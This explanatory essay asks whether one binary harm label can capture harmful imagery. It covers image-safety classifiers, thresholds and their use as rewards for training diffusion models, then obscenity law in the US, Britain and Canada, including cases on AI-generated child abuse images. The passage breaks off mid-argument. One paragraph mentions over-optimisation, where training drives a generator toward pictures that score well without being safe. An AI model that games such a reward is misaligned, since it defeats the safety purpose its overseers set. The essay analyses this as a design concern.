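# Can harmful visual content be captured by one binary label?

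## What a binary harm label is and how it becomes a reward

An image-safety classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns either a number for how likely the picture is to be harmful or a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A label with only two possible values, like this verdict, is a binary label. Websites use such labels to screen uploads. Companies that run text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written request (the prompt), use them to withhold some of the results. More recently, researchers have begun to train the models themselves on the output of safety classifiers. The classifier's number then becomes a reward, the quantity that training pushes a model to increase.

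People were sorting troubling pictures into two categories long before computers. For more than a century, courts have ruled on whether pictures are obscene, and film boards have decided whether the public may see a film and from what age. A photograph of an open wound may be used to teach surgery, report on a war or threaten someone, and it is an open question whether a single label can cover all three uses.

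A single label also covers very different harms. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives its classifier a list of ten categories, including hate, self-harm, propaganda and intellectual property infringement, and instructs it to answer only Yes or No to whether any of them is present. A drawing of a copyrighted cartoon character therefore gets the same label as a picture of a suicide.

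### How people's labels become a score

Building a classifier starts with a written policy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered the images used to train its DALL·E 2 generator. Staff wrote a specification of what counted as sexual content and graphic violence, gathered a few hundred examples and counter-examples for each, and trained a first classifier on them. They then searched for images that this classifier had probably got wrong, sent those to human labellers, and retrained it. Finally, they ran the retrained classifier on hundreds of millions of images.

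Because the policy is set before pictures are labelled, a label records whether a picture breaks a particular set of rules. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) relabelled pictures from UnsafeBench, an existing test collection, using Google's own policies. The pictures were unchanged, but so many went from "unsafe" to "safe" that, for violence and dangerous content, the team replaced its usual accuracy measure with the rate at which classifiers flagged harmless pictures.

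Labellers do not always agree, and the usual procedures produce a final label that does not show this. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three people judged each of 1,000 generated images and the majority decided, so an image that split them two to one got the same label as one on which all three agreed. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 generated images and reached a good inter-rater reliability of 0.786 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). They then discussed their disagreements until every image had one label, but the consensus labels alone do not show which images they disagreed on. Some labels come from a model instead of people. The ShieldGemma Team had a larger Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, produce labels from the policy and a few worked examples.

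From the labels, a model learns to output a number. Training adjusts the model until its output is close to 1 for pictures marked unsafe and close to 0 for the others, and a new picture lands somewhere in between. Classifiers built on language models get there by another road. ShieldGemma 2 takes in the picture, the policy and the question of whether the picture violates it, and the score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. Leaving out two tuning constants:

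score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service defines such a score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, which is different from how bad the picture is. A clearly sexual but only mildly explicit photograph could score 0.99, while a horrifying picture that is hard to make out could score 0.4. For a classifier to predict severity, its labels have to record severity. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), annotators recorded it by rating each of five harms on a four-point scale, considering how graphic the picture was and whether it seemed to depict the harm deliberately.

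The doubtful cases can also be dropped before training. *GuardPaint* (2026) excluded every picture whose score fell close to the cut-off, because any label there would have been arbitrary. This is sensible engineering, but the resulting classifier has learned mostly from easy pictures.

### Where to cut

To turn a score into a binary label, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a picture counts as unsafe. A harmless picture above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful one at or below it is a false negative. In the following invented example, a panel has agreed which five of ten pictures are harmful.

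| Picture | Panel's view | Score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl of fruit | harmless | 0.02 | safe | safe | safe |
| Flyer threatening a named neighbour | harmful | 0.15 | unsafe | safe (wrong) | safe (wrong) |
| Swimmers in bikinis | harmless | 0.30 | unsafe (wrong) | safe | safe |
| Marble nude in a museum | harmless | 0.45 | unsafe (wrong) | safe | safe |
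| Staged dog fight | harmful | 0.55 | unsafe | unsafe | safe (wrong) |
| Boxer with a bloody nose | harmless | 0.60 | unsafe (wrong) | unsafe (wrong) | safe |
| Operation, from a surgery textbook | harmless | 0.70 | unsafe (wrong) | unsafe (wrong) | safe |
| Beating, filmed by the attackers | harmful | 0.75 | unsafe | unsafe | safe (wrong) |
| Sexual photograph posted without consent | harmful | 0.90 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
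| Close-up of a killing | harmful | 0.97 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **False positives / false negatives** | | | **4 / 0** | **2 / 1** | **0 / 3** |

Raising the threshold removes false positives and adds false negatives. No threshold gets all ten right, and even the best one, just above 0.70, misses the flyer and the dog fight. A better classifier would make fewer of these mistakes, but it wouldn't change the labels in the panel's column, which are taken as given here. Someone choosing pictures for a young children's site might well label the boxer harmful.

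The right threshold for a classifier depends on which kind of mistake is worse, which the classifier can't determine. In 2022 OpenAI set its thresholds to catch nearly everything, reasoning that it is easier to teach a generator something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed did not break the company's policy. They also skewed the remaining captions, where "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) instead bases the threshold on the distribution of scores. Its example blocks the 5% of 40,904 images with the highest sexual-content scores, which puts the threshold far below the customary 0.5 or 0.9. The paper adds that the right threshold depends on the use and the expected audience.

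Some services let the customer decide what to block. The OpenAI moderation service returns a true-or-false field named "flagged" and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In its documentation's example, a single frame from a war film has a violence score above 0.8. Whether to block the film depends on more than that frame, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, so a threshold of 0.8 may flag different images after an upgrade.

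### From a score to a reward

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Ordinary training makes such a model imitate the pictures it learned from, including ones that nobody wants imitated, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. Training against a reward comes afterwards. The model generates some pictures, another program scores each one, and an update makes the model a little more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones, after which the cycle repeats. The reward can be any number a computer can calculate. For example, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the size of the image file as one of its rewards.

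The method that Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, adapted to images compares each picture with others made from the same prompt. Say that four pictures earn safety rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, where the reward is 1 minus the harm score. Their average is 0.6. The update favours the first two, leaves the third alone and works hardest against the last. (The method also divides by the spread of the four rewards, so that prompts with large and small differences count alike.)

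All of this uses a continuous score. A hard reward applies the threshold first, giving 1 to every picture on the safe side and 0 to the rest. With a cut at 0.5, the first three pictures all get 1, and raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 adds no reward, which changes what the model can learn from a group of pictures. In a preliminary experiment, Xue and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when a score for human aesthetic preference exceeded 0.28, and the model learned to get it. *RubricRL* (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly. Hard rewards reached 84.68% on GenEval, a test of whether a picture has the right objects, counts and colours, while continuous ones reached 81.70%. The gain came on criteria with a clear pass or fail, such as counting, while finer scores worked better for matters of nuance. Neither experiment was about safety, but they show that a hard reward is not a mistake in itself,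 provided that what it marks really has two states.

Published safety systems mostly use the continuous score, often one learned from binary labels. An early example of this approach is *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023). People labelled some 27,000 pictures "good" or "bad" according to whether they matched a prompt such as "two green dogs on the table". Labellers could skip pictures that were hard to judge, and they skipped 5%. The researchers trained a reward function to predict the labels, then used it to train the image generator. They chose binary labels because their criteria were fairly clear, and suggested rankings for anything more subjective. Judging harm is surely more subjective than counting objects in a picture.

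Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, give a clear definition of a learned score. If Y is 1 when a person labels picture X benign and 0 otherwise, the reward is r(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that the person labels X benign. They used this reward to steer a trained generator without retraining it. One test targeted stock-photo watermarks, which are either present or absent, and about three minutes of labelling cut the share of church pictures with them from 11.4% to 0.76%.

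Later systems use the same method for nudity and violence. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) adds up two outputs of a pornography classifier, counting "neutral" positively and "porn" negatively, and trains the generator to raise the total. It also needed a reward for matching a cleaned-up description of the picture, since a generator trained on safety alone might drift towards arbitrary images. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small steering program, which earns reward as a blended harm score falls during generation. The network that estimates this score during generation learns partly from the score itself and partly from a binary label made by thresholding it at 0.5.

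A continuous reward gives training a smoother signal, but it does not restore information the labels left out. If the labellers never recorded how severe a harm was or whom it affected, the score mostly reflects the model's confidence that they would label the content harmful.

### Three uses of the label, and three tests

People ask a binary label to do three jobs, and it may be good at one and bad at another.

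The label can serve as a *decision* about what happens to one image. OpenAI's 2026 safety document *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a monitor that checks each finished image and blocks it if it violates policy. The image either reaches the user or doesn't, so the outcome is binary regardless of the reasoning behind it.

When the label is used as a measurement, results are reported as the percentage of images marked harmful. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) built its reward without a safe/unsafe classifier, using the direction between safe and unsafe descriptions in a model that links text with images. It still reported success as the share of inappropriate images, which was 18.07%, against 48.9% for the original generator. Such figures depend on who or what marks the images. On the 400 human-labelled images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, three safety checkers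 matched the human consensus 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time.

As a *training signal*, the label or its score becomes a reward that a generator is trained to increase. This is the most demanding use. A classifier that errs on one picture in a hundred may be fine for blocking uploads, but training steers a generator towards whatever scores well, which can include the pictures the classifier gets wrong. Lamba and colleagues describe this as over-optimisation, where the reward goes up in ways that no longer serve its purpose.

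Whether a binary label captures harm then comes down to things one can check:

1. Competent judges agree on the label.
2. The label stays the same when the caption, the audience, the country or the year changes and the picture does not.
3. Training towards the label yields the pictures people wanted.

Agreement alone is weak evidence, because raters trained on the same policy may agree about the policy and not about harm. Stability is harder to achieve. For example, words printed across a harmless picture can make it unsafe, a case that *ShieldGemma 2* places outside its classifier's scope. A label that depends only on the visual scene cannot be right both with and without the words. The test of training needs its own experiments, since a label could pass the tests of agreement and stability and still make a poor reward. A decision can tolerate some instability if the people making it know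 the audience and can revisit it later.

Some of the best evidence on agreement and stability comes from courts and film boards. Datasets usually record only the label, but judges write down their reasons, and outvoted judges often publish theirs. Film boards explain many of their ratings, hear appeals, and sometimes rate the same film again decades later, which is close to repeating a measurement on the same picture. This evidence is an imperfect fit because obscenity is a legal category that differs from harm, and a board rates a whole film while a classifier gets one frame. Court cases also make ordinary pictures look more contentious than they are, because they involve pictures people were willing to fight over.

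## How United States courts decide whether an image is obscene

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects most speech from government bans, and pictures and films count as speech. Obscenity, which covers certain sexual material, is an exception, and the government may ban the sale of a work that a court finds obscene. The court has to answer yes or no, as a classifier does, but it applies a written test that lawyers can argue over and that judges have rewritten several times since the nineteenth century.

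### From the most susceptible reader to the average person

The early test came from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), about a pamphlet that claimed to reveal what Catholic priests asked women in confession. Chief Justice Cockburn held that a publication was obscene if it tended to corrupt people who were open to such influence and might come across it. Some American courts adopted the rule, and Indian courts kept it far longer. A judge could use it to condemn a whole book, even an anatomy textbook, because of one passage's effect on the most impressionable person who might read it.

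In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two men who sold books and pictures by post, and held for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. But it rejected the *Hicklin* rule, because the rule could catch serious work about sex. After that, juries had to consider a work in full and ask whether its main theme would appeal to an average person's prurient interest, judged by "contemporary community standards". Material appealed to prurient interest if it tended to excite lustful thoughts.

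Community standards are the norms of a place and time. The trial judge in Roth told jurors to disregard the effect on the young, the immature, the highly prudish and the worldly, and to consider the community as a whole, educated and uneducated, religious and irreligious. The jurors were given no measurement of that community, so they had to imagine it.

The defendants objected that the law was punishing thoughts, since prosecutors had not shown that the material led anyone to act. The Court replied that prosecutors didn't need to show this, because the Constitution does not protect obscenity. A conviction is therefore poor evidence of harm, since jurors decided only whether the material was prurient by the standards of the day. Official inquiries have not settled the question of harm either. UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*, a law-school teaching page, describes two presidential commissions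 on pornography. The first, in 1970, recommended dropping all criminal penalties except where minors were the subjects or the buyers. The second, under President Reagan, wanted to keep enforcing the laws against hard-core material even when only adults were involved.

The two men also complained that words like "obscene" do not mean the same thing to everyone, everywhere, at all times. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that there would be marginal cases but did not think these made the law too vague to enforce.

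### Nine justices and no agreed test

Many cases turned out to be marginal. Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, where he showed *Les Amants*, a French film by Louis Malle. The state objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. Three Ohio judges convicted him and fined him $2,500. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of more than two justices. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Goldberg, applied *Roth* and found the film not obscene. Justices Black and Douglas thought that convicting anyone for showing a film violated the First Amendment. Justice Stewart would have let states ban only hard-core pornography. He declined to define it but wrote "I know it when I see it", as quoted in MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio*.

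Justice Stewart's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it," describes a real ability, though people often repeat it as a joke about lazy judging. Someone can sort pictures consistently without being able to state the rule, and classifiers learn from labels made this way. A classifier trained on Stewart's verdicts might have predicted his decisions quite well. It would have been less useful to a cinema manager in Ohio, who had to guess before showing a film whether it would satisfy a majority of nine justices with different ideas of what was obscene.

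Brennan's opinion also accepted that the meaning of "obscene" could change over time, but not that it could vary from county to county. He quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had written in 1913 that the word would have "a varying meaning from time to time". A verdict from 1913 therefore need not hold in 1964. Brennan argued that if one town could convict, exhibitors everywhere would be afraid to show the film. *Les Amants* had already played in about a hundred cities, including two others in Ohio.

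In *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), a case about the eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill*, three justices proposed that material must be "utterly without redeeming social value" before a state could ban it. They never won a fourth vote for that wording. After *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the Court largely gave up on a common test. Each justice applied his own, and if at least five thought the material was protected, the Court reversed the conviction without further explanation. It decided thirty-one cases this way.

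The *Redrup* practice was a majority vote among raters working from different policies. In *ShieldCLIP*, by contrast, the majority label came from three people answering the same question. A publisher who won under *Redrup* learned that one magazine was lawful but almost nothing about whether the next issue would be. The thirty-one outcomes are also lopsided as data because the practice produced only reversals. Chief Justice Burger later complained that the practice had turned the Court into "an unreviewable board of censorship".

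### The three parts of the *Miller* test

The U.S. Supreme Court replaced all this in *Miller v. California* (1973) with a test that American courts still use. Marvin Miller had mailed out brochures for illustrated sex books. A restaurant manager in Newport Beach opened one of the envelopes with his mother, and they complained to the police. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a work is obscene only if a jury finds all of the following. The table includes two later changes, discussed below.

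| Part of the test | What the jury must find | Does it vary by community? |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient appeal | The average person would find that the work, as a whole, appeals to prurient interest | Yes |
| Patent offensiveness | The work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines | Yes, within limits set by *Jenkins* (1974) |
| Lack of serious value | The work, as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | No, since *Pope* (1987) |

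The obscenity test has more structure than most safety labels, but very little of that structure is visible in the verdict. Its three yes-or-no findings can combine in eight ways, only one of which makes an image obscene. A medical book with graphic illustrations, which was Burger's own example, is not obscene because it has scientific value. A dull nude may also be found not obscene, because it appeals to nobody's prurient interest. Both get the same verdict, and a jury that acquits doesn't say which part of the test the prosecution failed to prove.

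The majority rejected Brennan's national standard. Burger wrote that the country was "too big and too diverse" for one standard of what is prurient or offensive, and that the people of Maine or Mississippi need not accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. He answered Brennan's point about frightened exhibitors by arguing that a national standard also suppresses material, since it keeps works out of places where people would accept them. If Las Vegas tolerates a magazine and a town in Mississippi does not, a single standard has to override one of them. Both men seem to have been right about the drawbacks of the other's rule. The problem Brennan worried about has grown since, because people in every county can open the same website.

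The majority also accepted that two juries might disagree about the same material. A judge in Los Angeles County had dismissed an earlier prosecution of Miller over the same brochures before a jury in neighbouring Orange County convicted him. The dismissal is only a rough parallel, because it came at least partly from the prosecution's failure to present evidence that state law required. At the Orange County trial, a police officer who specialised in obscenity gave the evidence about California's standards. He had carried out a statewide survey and had testified as an expert 26 times in the previous year.

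Brennan had written the *Roth* opinion, but by 1973 he had come to think that no wording could separate obscene from protected material well enough to justify punishing sales to consenting adults. He would still have let states shield children and unwilling viewers. Burger replied that this required drawing the same line, and that Brennan had not explained how to draw it more precisely for those purposes. The reply is fair, though a vague line does less damage when it only decides who may see a work than when it decides whether the work may be sold at all.

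A year later, *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) limited how far a local jury could go. Jurors in Albany, Georgia, had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film with an Oscar-nominated performance. All nine justices voted to reverse. The film contained some nudity, but the camera stayed off the actors' bodies during sex, and the Court held that no jury could find this patently offensive, whatever the local standards were. Communities may therefore set their own threshold, but only within limits that the Supreme Court enforces. Enforcing them required the justices to watch films again, which they had hoped to stop doing.

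In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in a work. The judge at the trial of two attendants from adult bookshops in Rockford had instead told the jury to ask how ordinary adults in Illinois would see the magazines' value. The Court rejected that instruction because a work's value does not depend on its local popularity. Justice Scalia concurred but doubted that anyone could assess artistic value objectively, since accomplished people had found art in a copy of a soup can.

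### One exhibition in several cities

The best-known case applying these rules to art was in Cincinnati. In April 1990 the city's Contemporary Arts Center opened *The Perfect Moment*, a retrospective of 175 photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, who had died the year before. On the same day a grand jury indicted the museum and its director, Dennis Barrie, over seven of the photographs. Five showed sexual and sadomasochistic acts between men, and two were portraits of children with their genitals visible. The exhibition had already been shown in Philadelphia, Chicago, Hartford and Berkeley, and it later went to Boston, but prosecutors brought no charges in any of those cities.

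Before the trial, the judge had to decide what "the work, taken as a whole" meant. The defence wanted the jury to consider the whole exhibition, which was mostly flowers, portraits and nudes. The judge ruled that each photograph was a whole work, so the jurors considered the seven without the other 168. Scoring a single frame with an image classifier also treats that frame as the whole work, usually without any debate about whether it should be.

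The prosecution relied mostly on the pictures themselves. The defence called museum directors and critics, who explained why they considered the photographs serious art. The jury acquitted on every charge. Jurors told reporters afterwards that they had found the sexual pictures lewd but, after hearing the experts, couldn't call them worthless as art. If that was their reasoning, they found against the museum on the parts of the *Miller* test that vary by community but acquitted it because of the photographs' artistic value, which the test doesn't judge by community standards.

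The case does concern local standards, as it is usually told, but the cities differed in whether they chose to prosecute. Cincinnati's jurors left the photographs as lawful there as they were in Boston. A collection of rulings would contain only one entry for this exhibition, because the other cities brought no charges. Prosecutions have also become rarer. Teaching American History's *Roth v. US*, an introduction to that case, describes a drastic fall and attributes it to changing social mores and the difficulty of applying the test to new technology. Where prosecutors have stopped bringing cases, the absence of convictions is weak evidence of what the public thinks of the material.

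### The same magazine for a father and his son

Whether an image is legally obscene can depend on the buyer's age. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Sam Ginsberg, a shop owner who sold a sixteen-year-old boy two magazines containing photographs of nude women. The magazines were not obscene for adults, so Ginsberg could lawfully have sold them to an adult. But New York had a separate definition for buyers under seventeen, based on the material's appeal to minors, whether adults considered it suitable for them and whether it had any value for them.

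Whether a magazine is obscene can depend on the customer's age, which cannot be determined from the magazine itself. A shopkeeper can see the customer, but websites mostly could not. In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial sites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the vote was six to three, and the majority held that the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally.

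The Texas law effectively gives a picture two labels, one for adults and one for minors, and requires the site to find out which applies. American constitutional law allows this only for sexual material, as the Supreme Court made clear in a 2011 case about video games. Candeub (2026), in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, welcomes the decision on the Texas law as a sign that judges may have become more open to controlling pornographic images. He argues for stricter regulation, so this is partly a hope. If he is right, American courts could start to become stricter again after decades of growing more lenient.

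### Where a single label works

The law comes closest to a reliable binary label with pictures of child sexual abuse. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a bookseller sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The state's highest court threw out his conviction because the statute could also reach medical and educational works. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the *Miller* test did not apply. Jurors didn't need to consider the average person's reaction, local standards or the work as a whole, and a sexual picture of a real child could be illegal without being obscene.

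The reason is that making such a picture requires abusing a child. The picture is a permanent record of that abuse, its circulation hurts the child again, and its sale pays for more abuse. None of this depends on the viewer, the city, the year or the caption. The Court thought the artistic or educational value of such material was slight at most. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it went further and let states punish people for keeping the pictures at home, although *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) had given adults the right to keep ordinary obscene material there.

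For this material, the label records whether an event happened, regardless of how viewers react to the picture. A speaker in the Hoover Institution's *I Know It When I See It* calls this area of law "relatively well settled" since 1982, and contrasts it with the long struggle to define obscenity. The remaining hard cases are at the edge, where courts have to decide whether a picture of a naked child is a "lewd exhibition" or a family photograph. People can disagree about this, as they did over the two portraits in Cincinnati, which the jury cleared.

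Legislators tried three times to carry this success over to other kinds of images, and the Supreme Court stopped them each time.

*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) concerned sexual images that show no real child. In 1996 Congress had extended the federal ban on child pornography to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual situation, including computer-generated ones. The Court held that the reasoning of *Ferber* did not apply to these images because no child was abused in making them. The law also made no exception for valuable works, and the majority noted that the ban could cover a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. The government argued that abusers might use such images to seduce children or to stimulate their own desires. The Court found the link to actual abuse too remote to justify a ban on speech.

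In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), Robert Stevens had sold videos of real dog fights, and a federal law made it a crime to sell depictions of illegal cruelty to animals. The case resembles *Ferber*, as Justice Alito argued in dissent, because people commit a crime to make the video. The other eight justices struck the law down, mainly because it was far too broad. It covered any depiction of an animal being wounded or killed if the act was illegal where the picture was sold, even if it was legal where it happened. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so selling an ordinary hunting video there could be a crime. The government proposed that judges weigh the value of each kind of speech against its harm to society, which Chief Justice Roberts called "startling and dangerous". The comparison with *Ferber* may still be better than the result suggests, because the Court left open whether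 a law limited to the worst videos would survive, and Congress passed a narrower one the same year.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California ban on selling certain violent video games to minors. The law's definition of those games was modelled on obscenity law. The majority held that obscenity covers only sex and that the country had no tradition of keeping violence from children, citing the violence in Grimm's fairy tales. It also found that the psychological studies did not show that the games made children act aggressively. Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked what sense it made to keep a picture of a nude woman from a thirteen-year-old boy while letting him buy a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman.

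Obscenity is a poor measure of harm. Under American law, a video of a beating, filmed by the attackers to humiliate the victim, is not obscene unless it is also sexual, while a consensual sex film may well be obscene. Both results are errors if the aim is to measure harm, and no change in the threshold for obscenity would correct them.

### Images made by AI

Image generators challenge the clearest of these distinctions, the one between a real child and an invented one. The leading case so far is *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images behind the charges show no actual child.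 He is charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a minor.

A trial judge dismissed only the possession charge in 2025, and the appeals court agreed in August 2026. The appeals judges reasoned that *Ferber* and *Osborne* do not directly apply because the images show no real child, which leaves *Stanley*, the case that protects possession of obscene material at home. The government offered several reasons for an exception, such as the danger that offenders would use the images to groom children. According to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Supreme Court had already rejected the same arguments in 2002, and a lower court can't overrule it. The judges also found research inconclusive on whether viewing such material leads to abuse. No jury has yet decided whether the images are obscene, and at this stage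 the court assumed that the charges were true.

Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, ruled on drawings in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* in 2025. Seaton argued that the law could not apply to his anime images because they showed no real children. The court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children are real or fictional. The two decisions are compatible because a jury had convicted Seaton of receiving the images, while the ruling for Anderegg concerns only keeping obscene images at home. Together they have the odd result that a person may have a right to keep a picture that it was a crime to make or receive.

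| Picture | Can the government punish selling it to adults? | Can it punish keeping it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual picture of a real child | Yes (*Ferber*) | Yes (*Osborne*) |
| Obscene picture of an invented child | Yes | No, in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |
| Sexual picture of an invented child, not obscene | No (*Ashcroft*) | No (*Ashcroft*) |
| Obscene picture of adults | Yes (*Miller*) | No (*Stanley*) |

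Many AI images fall between the first two rows because they are altered photographs of real children. The Supreme Court did not rule on such images in 2002, but said that they affect real children and so are closer to those in *Ferber*. In 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reported that most of the other federal AI cases its writer had seen involved altered images of real children.

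To use the table, a court must know whether a real child was involved, and a picture may no longer show that. Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance, noting that AI images have become virtually indistinguishable from photographs. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also thinks the case shows that the Court needs to clarify the law. Justice Thomas had already suggested in 2002 that the government might be able to regulate some images of invented children if technology ever made it impossible to prove that other images showed real ones. The two judges also cited a warning that offenders may alter photographs of real abuse to make them look computer-generated, so that a picture from the first row of the table would appear to belong in the second.

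## How courts in other countries decide the same question

In 1957 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the convictions of the translator and the publisher of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an adulterous affair. A London jury acquitted the novel's English publisher in 1960. The Supreme Court of Canada cleared the book by five votes to four in 1962, and two years later the Supreme Court of India upheld the conviction of a Bombay bookseller for selling it. The disagreement came partly from differences in taste, but the judges and jurors were also answering different questions. The main ones today are these:

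| Place | What the court decides about a work |
|---|---|
| United States | Would it appeal to an average person's prurient interest and offend community standards, and does it lack serious value? |
| England and Wales | Does it tend to deprave and corrupt the people likely to see it? |
| Canada | Does it exploit sex in a way that creates an unacceptable risk of harm? |
| India | Would it arouse lust in an average person, by current national standards and in its context? |
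| Japan | Does it needlessly excite sexual desire, offend an ordinary person's sense of shame and violate accepted sexual morality? |

### Britain and the likely viewer

Under the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, which applies in England and Wales, a work is obscene if its effect as a whole tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to see it, given all the circumstances. The phrase comes from *Hicklin*, but according to a guide by the writers' charity English PEN, the work must tend to corrupt a significant proportion of its likely audience.

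Under English obscenity law, the offence depends partly on who sees the material. In *R v Clayton and Halsey* (1963), two police officers had bought indecent photographs in a London shop. They admitted in court that they had seen many such pictures and that these had no effect on them. The appeal judges quashed the convictions for publishing the photographs to the officers, but let a conspiracy conviction stand because the shop meant to sell to ordinary customers too.

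Corruption is also different from disgust. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press defines "obscene" in everyday use as "filthy, lewd, or disgusting" and notes that the legal meaning is narrower in some ways and possibly wider in others. A picture can even fall outside the legal meaning because it is so revolting that it puts viewers off what it shows. English obscenity law isn't only about sex. In the 1960s prosecutors charged a chewing-gum company over the battle scenes on cards it sold to children, which American obscenity law could not have covered. The High Court held that magistrates should have heard psychiatrists on how such pictures affect a child.

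A jury that finds a work obscene must still acquit if publishing it was for the public good, in the interests of science, literature, art, learning or something similar. The list for films is slightly narrower. Experts may testify on this, and the defence called thirty-five witnesses at the 1960 *Chatterley* trial. The jurors acquitted but never said whether they thought the novel was harmless, or corrupting but worth publishing.

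A jury applied the test to modern pornography in *R v Peacock* (2012). Michael Peacock had sold DVDs of fisting, urination and sadomasochism between consenting men. He advertised them on Craigslist, on his own website and in a magazine, where the Metropolitan Police noticed them (UK Human Rights Blog, *Making a Fist of It*, 2012). After a four-day trial, the jury unanimously found him not guilty on all six charges (Green, *Obscenity victory*, 2012).

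All twelve jurors agreed on all six verdicts, but English jurors give no reasons, so it's unclear why they agreed. They may have thought the films wouldn't harm anybody, or only that they wouldn't harm the gay men who would seek them out. Peacock told the Law Gazette that he had noticed "a distinct change in their reactions over the course of the trial". If he was right, they might have reached different verdicts on the first morning.

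One acquittal does not bind the next jury, but the police unit involved planned to discuss obscenity guidelines with prosecutors and the British film board. In 2019 prosecutors adopted guidance under which they would not normally charge anyone over depictions of consensual acts that cause no serious harm and have no link to other crimes, if the likely audience is adult. Antoniou (2013), in *R v Peacock*, counts juries' ability to recognise change among the strengths of the 1959 Act, but someone has to stand trial before anyone learns whether a jury has recognised it.

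### Canada's attempt to judge by harm

Canadian law defines obscenity as the "undue exploitation" of sex, alone or together with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. Judges used to decide what was undue by considering what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing, which could include much that they did not want to see themselves.

*R v Butler* (1992) tied tolerance to harm. Donald Butler ran a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented hard-core videotapes. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the obscenity law but reinterpreted it, so that the greater the risk of harm from a work, the less the community could be taken to tolerate it. Harm here meant making people more likely to act antisocially, above all making men more likely to mistreat women. The Court sorted explicit material accordingly:

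- Sex with violence would almost always be obscene.
- Sex that degraded or dehumanised somebody would be obscene if the risk of harm was substantial.
- Other sex between adults would generally be lawful.

A work could still be lawful if the sexual material served a real artistic purpose. The performers' consent alone did not make a work lawful, because the Court thought apparent consent could make a scene more degrading.

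The justices in *Butler* conceded that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to prove. They held that Parliament could act on a reasoned apprehension of harm, and could reasonably presume that such images change attitudes. This may be a defensible basis for a law, but it means that a *Butler* verdict records the risk a judge infers from watching a tape, rather than measured harm.

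*R v Labaye* (2005) went further, in a case about conduct, with no pictures involved. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a club in Montreal where members had group sex behind a locked door, and prosecutors charged him over "acts of indecency". The Quebec Court of Appeal had upheld his conviction while overturning that of another club owner, James Kouri, which doesn't say much for the predictability of the tolerance test. The Supreme Court acquitted Labaye by seven votes to two. It dropped community tolerance as the test of indecency and required prosecutors to prove two things:

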